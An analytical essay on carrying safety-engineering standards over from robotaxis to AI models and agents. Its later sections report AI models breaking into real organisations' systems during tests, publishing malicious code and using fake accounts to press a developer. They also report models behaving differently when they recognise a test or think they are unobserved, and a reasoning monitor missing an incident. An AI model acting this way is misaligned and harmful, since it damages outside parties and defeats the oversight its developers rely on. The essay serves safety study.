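The benefit varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. A car can also be in this kind of crash without being at fault, for example when someone hits it from behind at a red light.

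Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but that figure is based on about three crashes. Waymo classified a crash's severity as unknown when it couldn't get the police report in time, so a few more cases could noticeably change the percentage. It doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

The analysis is also limited to surface streets in five urban areas with little snow, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. It combines miles driven with many versions of the software, and its human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which Koopman and Widen object to. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed the problem of old cars in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. They found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's vehicles than for human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer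 than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024, covering about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 68% for these crashes and 81% for injury crashes. The second figure is very close to Waymo's, but the mileage still came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

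The results for individual cities agree less well. The first column of figures is Waymo's, and the second is from IIHS.

| City | Injury crashes, to June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The columns count different crashes in different periods, and the IIHS sample for Austin was small. In San Francisco, Waymo's weighting by area may also matter, because it sets the human benchmark at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, far above the 2.49 in Los Angeles. Both analyses still make it very likely that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they drive, though the size of the advantage in a particular city is less certain.

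An analysis of crashes on surface streets also can't detect every safety problem, such as Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes.

### What Waymo's auditors checked

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, find evidence and manage the process, then interviewed employees to check that they followed them. For remote assistance, they examined training and spent several days watching operations.

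Waymo says the safety case programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard on the structure of such arguments, and a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. It says the remote assistance programme met another AVSC document. Waymo doesn't mention UL 4600 in the announcement.

These audits are useful evidence that Waymo's staff follow a working process, but much weaker evidence that the safety case's conclusions are correct. Checking whether its cars recognise a closed lane would have required a different kind of examination.

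### The older figure on UL's page

UL Standards & Engagement's web page *Autonomous Vehicles* may give readers the impression that self-driving cars are less safe than conventional ones. It lists 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for conventional ones, without a date or source.

Both numbers match those in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2015 University of Michigan study by Schoettle and Sivak. They counted 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles, almost all driven by test cars from the Google project that later became Waymo. Eight were rear-end collisions, all the injuries were minor, and the self-driving cars were not at fault in any of the 11. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the self-driving rate ran from 4.5 to 16.3 crashes per million miles, which overlapped the interval for conventional cars.

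The comparison also mixes two units, a problem Waymo explains in general terms. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. The 4.1 figure is a rate of crashes, while 9.1 is the rate at which self-driving cars were involved in them. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so a comparable human rate would be roughly 7.3. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about nine crashes over the same distance, and the difference between nine and 11 could easily be chance.

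Three months later, a Virginia Tech study that Google commissioned reversed the ranking. It used data from an earlier study that recorded ordinary people's driving, including crashes nobody reported to the police. After adjusting for these crashes and for severity, the researchers estimated 3.2 crashes per million miles for the self-driving cars and 4.2 for conventional ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Crash Rates Lower for Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

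The 2015 figure was a reasonable early estimate, and Schoettle and Sivak were careful about its limits. But it describes test cars that usually had a person ready to take over, and software that is now more than ten years old. A page that promotes UL 4600 shouldn't cite the figure without a date.

### What would isolate the effect of a standard

Waymo's low crash rate reflects its whole operation, including the sensors, maps, software, choice of streets and staff, so it can't show that UL 4600 or ISO 26262 works. To credit a standard, researchers would need to know what the rate would have been without it. Waymo also never adopted UL 4600 as its only method. Waymo (2020) discussed it among several approaches to assessing safety and found none of them fully sufficient.

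Comparing companies that follow UL 4600 with companies that don't would be subject to selection bias, and conformity reports and mileage are mostly private. It would probably be hard to find a large carmaker that ignores ISO 26262 to use as a comparison.

Research on workplace inspections offers better models. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, and ISHN's *Study* describes how Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this to measure the effect of inspections. Random choice removes selection bias because careful and careless employers are equally likely to be inspected. For UL 4600, a regulator could recruit robotaxi and truck developers that want an outside assessment and draw lots to decide which are assessed first. Researchers would then compare the two groups before the second is assessed.

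If assessment cut injury crashes by a fifth from Waymo's current rate, each group in a trial like this would have to drive about 530 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total is almost four times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had driven by June 2026. Researchers could instead count near misses, which are more common, but they would have to show that fewer near misses lead to fewer injuries.

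Researchers could also compare similar products on either side of a legal threshold. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* uses a federal rule that gave inspection priority to workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise much alike. The 10,001-pound limit in the BUILD America 250 Act would create a similar threshold for safety cases. Researchers could compare vans slightly above and below that weight, if there were enough of them and manufacturers didn't make their vans lighter to avoid the rule.

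None of the certification studies described here covers ISO/IEC 42001 or UL 3115. Only two UL 3115 certificates have been announced, too few so far for a statistical study. ISO/IEC 42001 has more certificate holders, but it is only three years old, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues had 22 years of certification records.

The lack of outcome data may be a longer-lasting problem. American employers record injuries in a standard form, and robotaxi companies must report crashes. There is no comparable register of dangerous answers given by medical chatbots or databases deleted by agents. Until companies or regulators collect such figures for both certified and uncertified products, researchers can't repeat the OHSAS 18001 studies for AI.

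## Can these methods be applied to general-purpose models and software agents?

Without outcome data for chatbots and agents, the best way to judge a safety method is to check whether its assumptions hold for them. A coffee maker has one job, but the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can't list in advance what customers will do with it. One company may use the model to draft wedding speeches and another to administer servers. Parts of every method in the standards still work, but much more for a particular product built on the model than for the model itself.

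### Hazard analysis when nobody can set the limits

A risk assessment under ISO 12100 begins by defining the limits of the machine. A company that runs a server agent can define such limits because it decides which servers the agent can reach and which tasks the agent gets. The developer of the underlying model can't do this for thousands of other companies' products.

Developers instead choose a few extremely severe harms and work backwards to their possible causes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment (a model acting against what its developers or users intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. This approach focuses attention on the worst outcomes, but it would miss a medical chatbot that gives 400 dangerous answers a month.

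Roel Dobbe, a system-safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued in 2022 that harm from AI arises from how software, its users and the institutions around them interact, so studying the model alone misses many of the causes. In 2023 Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued that developers of general-purpose models should define an operating domain before assessing risk.

Dobbe builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, whose hazard analysis method, STPA, suits this approach. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, diagram the people and machines that control the process, look for control actions that could lead to a loss, and work out why each might happen. A person or machine can create a hazard by failing to take an action, taking it when they shouldn't, taking it at the wrong moment, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. For example, a loss could follow if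 nobody withdraws the server agent's credentials, or if an engineer withdraws them while a database is half moved.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to an agent that runs experiments on confidential code inside an AI company. The loss to prevent is the agent copying the code out of the company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario, and the paper uses STPA to find causes of the loss that such a safety case might miss. Combining the two methods this way is sensible, given the confirmation bias that Leveson sees in safety cases.

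*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out hazard analyses. The controllers in its diagram include the language model, the software that checks the model's output and the engineer on call. The hazards include two that testing the language model alone would not reveal: a report that goes out with unresolved validation errors, and a call to the model that nobody logs.

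*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists complexity and dependence on expert opinion as limitations of STPA. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Analysts can usually explain why an engineer might act too late, but they often can't explain why a model might delete a folder, so they have to assume that it might and design the controls accordingly. Researchers working on "AI control" take this approach furthest by looking for safeguards that would work even if the model tried to get around them.

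### Capability thresholds and integrity levels

Several AI developers have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

| | Integrity level | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | How dependable a safety function must be | How dangerous a model's abilities are |
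| Who defines it | A standards committee | Usually the developer |
| What follows from a higher grade | Lower permitted failure rates and stricter development methods | Stronger safeguards, typically without a permitted failure rate |

Both require more care as the danger grows, but a threshold doesn't specify how well the safeguards must work. Suppose a developer expects one serious attempt a year to misuse its model for a weapon, and society could tolerate one success in 500 years. By the reasoning used for the chemical plant, the safeguards may fail in at most 1 in 500 attempts, which corresponds to SIL 2.

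The calculation doesn't hold for an attacker, who, unlike an overheating plant, can try again with different words. If 1 wording in 500 gets past the safeguards, someone who tries 500 independent wordings has a 63% chance of success. If the developer closes accounts quickly enough to limit the attacker to 50 tries, the chance falls to about 10%. But anyone who learns of a successful wording may be able to reuse it deliberately, whereas users normally run into ordinary software bugs only by accident. ISO 21448 can leave deliberate abuse out of its scope, but developers of general-purpose models have to address it, so they also need methods from security, such as paying people to attack the safeguards.

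Showing that a model is below a threshold is also hard. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and the tasks were too easy to put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic.

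According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does. Such a threshold works more like a safety performance indicator than an integrity level.

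Before the August report, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have a good reason to change its own thresholds, for instance if the old definition was vague, but a carmaker can't rewrite ISO 26262 when its design turns out to need ASIL D.

### The operating domain in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests meant to take place in a simulation. Anthropic first reported this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth incident and published a longer analysis.

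One outside partner built all the tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's.

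The operating domain, in the vehicle standards' terms, was a closed network of practice machines. UL 4600 requires a vehicle or its supporting systems to detect when the vehicle has left its domain. Here, the boundary consisted of a network setting and a sentence in the instructions. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it searched old records.

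The models therefore had to detect for themselves that they were outside the domain, and they did it badly. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It eventually recognised its mistake and stopped attacking, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the episode, so the stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence against this, and in reruns it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

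Anthropic had also run the models without their usual protections against cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests. This is reasonable in a closed network, but it made the safety of outsiders depend heavily on the network being closed. The technology site TechSpot points to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another party. Analysts applying STPA to the whole test would have asked who had to confirm that the network was closed, and what would happen if each party thought the other had done it.

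The instructions had a gap too, because they didn't state which systems the model was allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. It had no safe state that it could reach by itself.

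These incidents also show why an average failure rate can be misleading. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. If that rate were treated as a probability of failure, it would be low enough for SIL 4. But when Anthropic recreated the misconfigured test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The average was low because few runs had both an open connection and a task that made the model likely to use it.

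Suppose 1 test in 10,000 has this combination. With Mythos 5, 100,000 tests would then lead to about 8 break-ins. Two newer models behaved harmfully about 30% of the time in the simulations, which would reduce the number to about 3. A separate check that caught nine out of ten open connections would reduce it from 8 to 0.8 without any change to the model. Removing the hazard first, as ISO 12100 requires, therefore makes sense here too.

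Isolation isn't possible for every agent, however, because many commercial agents need the internet to do their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the malicious code. It did this without leaving its network boundary, which included the whole internet.

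For general-purpose models and software agents, an operating domain has to consist of permissions, such as a list of allowed sites, accounts and actions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict list of permitted network connections where possible. It also recommends stating the scope of the task in the agent's instructions and assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The agencies call the technology "super intelligence", and their definition of an agent would cover the server agent.

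A chatbot's domain is harder to enforce because it is a range of subjects. The developer can add a filter that rejects questions outside that range, but a filter that has to classify questions by meaning is usually another learned component with its own errors.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could make in a safety case. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider the model safe. Also in 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues argued that both companies and regulators could use safety cases for such models.

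In an early attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One, an argument from inability, is that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Another is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat, which resembles the question of completeness in any hazard analysis.

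Four claims support the conclusion that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of the training process, and tests of the current models. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. For example, if a model could hide misalignment from the tests, earlier models might have hidden it too, and the good experience with them would add little. The invented safety case for closed freeway lanes had the same problem when the map and the cameras failed on the same closures.

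It is also difficult to say what measurement would disprove such a claim. Nobody can count unknown misalignment the way a robotaxi company can count its vehicles' entries into closed lanes.

Researchers at a British doctoral centre for safe AI want developers of frontier AI to draw more on established safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they rework earlier sketches into a case study on dangerous weapons and deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well to hide other aims. They define a safety case in terms of "a given context", which is easier to specify for the server agent than for a model on general sale.

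Cotra (2026) is more doubtful in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She values outside evaluation but worries that the science can't yet support talk of verifying and auditing. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. On this view, the comparison with UL 4600 is misleading because it suggests that the field is as mature as vehicle engineering, which has established ways to measure properties such as braking distance.

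A supporter of safety cases could reply that writing down the argument shows where measurements are missing, and that waiting for settled methods means deploying models with no argument at all. How much these methods help depends largely on what kind of problem misalignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, distinguishes people who think the main need is operational excellence from those who think the problems go well beyond it. Drills, checklists and audits could greatly reduce the risk if the first group is right, but if the problems do go further, a company could carry out all of them conscientiously and still release a dangerous model.

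### When the product can recognise the test

Laboratory tests are reliable only if a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as it does in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. European regulators later added tests on ordinary roads. A language model may learn to recognise tests even if, unlike at Volkswagen, nobody intended it to.

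Suppose an agent passes all 300 of its tests, but the model recognised 270 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 30 are informative, and they show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, whereas 300 informative tests would show that it is below about 1%. The developer may not be able to find out which 30 they were.

In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

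More realistic tests would help, such as tests run on copies of real servers with real error reports. But a test with real consequences can hurt people, as the AISI incident shows, so some of the evidence has to come from monitoring ordinary use.

### Indicators in use

Safety performance indicators probably carry over better than any other method, because a company can count unwanted events without fully specifying what the agent should do. The US agencies' guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. Under the guidance, organisations should also set up severity scores. METR (2026) has rated incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what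 the user intended.

Software agents also leave far more records than most machines. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But the earlier, smaller search had missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident, so a low incident count can mean that the search left out relevant transcripts.

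An indicator can also depend on the behaviour it is meant to check. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the three original incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen did well, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. AISI reports a decline in visible reasoning, which may also make such monitors less useful.

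Indicators that don't depend on what the model writes are safer. A closed test network should have no connections to outside addresses, so a conventional program can count them and end the test at the first one, whatever the model writes about its surroundings. For an agent with internet access, a company could count attempts to use accounts or sites outside the agent's permissions. Harmful advice can't be counted this simply, because someone has to judge each answer.

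The US guidance also addresses the problem that Waymo's return to freeways raised. It says that after an incident, an organisation should verify and strengthen its containment before letting the agents resume.

### What METR could and could not conclude

Independent assessment of frontier AI currently differs from certification. METR has no agreed standard against which to check Anthropic's risk report, so its reviewers judge whether the report's argument is convincing. An independent assessor under UL 4600 has a narrower task, which is mainly to check that a safety case is complete and traceable.

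Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

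So METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not much of the argument for it. They relied on the argument from inability, which gets weaker as models become more capable. A buyer who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not learn this.

The internal version also contained examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone with only the public report, including an assessor, would probably have been too optimistic. But a reviewer can't run the monitors or question the staff just by having access to a written report.

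Anthropic could veto this review or remove parts of it. It did neither, although METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented. Anthropic later announced, on 15 October, that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

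Assessors can get wider access without the public seeing more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

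An assessor can also reject a company's argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report's February 2026 edition didn't adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. No certificate depended on that finding, so it had no automatic consequence, whereas a manufacturer whose coffee maker fails UL's tests can't use the UL mark.

The timing of an assessment also matters, because a UL 3115 certificate covers a version of a product that is for sale, while Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the company runs before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month. Repeated assessments of a whole company, like the surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001, would cover the time before release better than a single check at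 release. Unlike those audits, they would have to examine the models as well as the processes.

### Standards projects on agents

Official projects on agents have so far produced mostly guidance and vocabulary. NIST's is the most active of the projects described here, and part of it concerns identity. When an agent logs in to a server, the server should be able to determine which agent it is, whom it acts for and what it may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers the design of systems for this. If such systems work, a company can withdraw one agent's access without locking out the engineer who started it.

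A draft from NIST (2026) classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, which may lead to new guidelines on responding to incidents. In *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is setting up a group to keep agents identifiable and under human control. ITU focus groups do preparatory work, and other ITU committees adopt the standards.

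Two ISO/IEC projects would also apply to some agents, although neither is specifically about them. ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, would help the company that runs the server agent decide what its engineers need to see. TS 22440, on functional safety, would matter if an agent controlled machinery or helped verify braking software.

| Project | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Practices for agent incidents, from NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0 published in October, voluntary |
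| Classification of attacks on agents, from NIST | Public draft, with comments due by 18 December |
| Incident management, from NIST | Workshop report published in November, with updated guidelines among the planned work |
| Agent identity and authorisation, from Booth at NIST | Second article in a series published on 27 October |
| Trust and identity for people and agents, from the ITU | Focus group launched in July |
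| ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight | Draft sent to national bodies in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI and functional safety | In development, with the committee vote on part 3 closed in April |

Of these documents, only TS 22440 is due to contain requirements that a manufacturer could fail to meet, and it covers only safety functions. A company that runs an agent on a server can already use the American guidance to restrict the agent's network access and rehearse a shutdown, but it would have to decide for itself how many failed shutdowns to accept.
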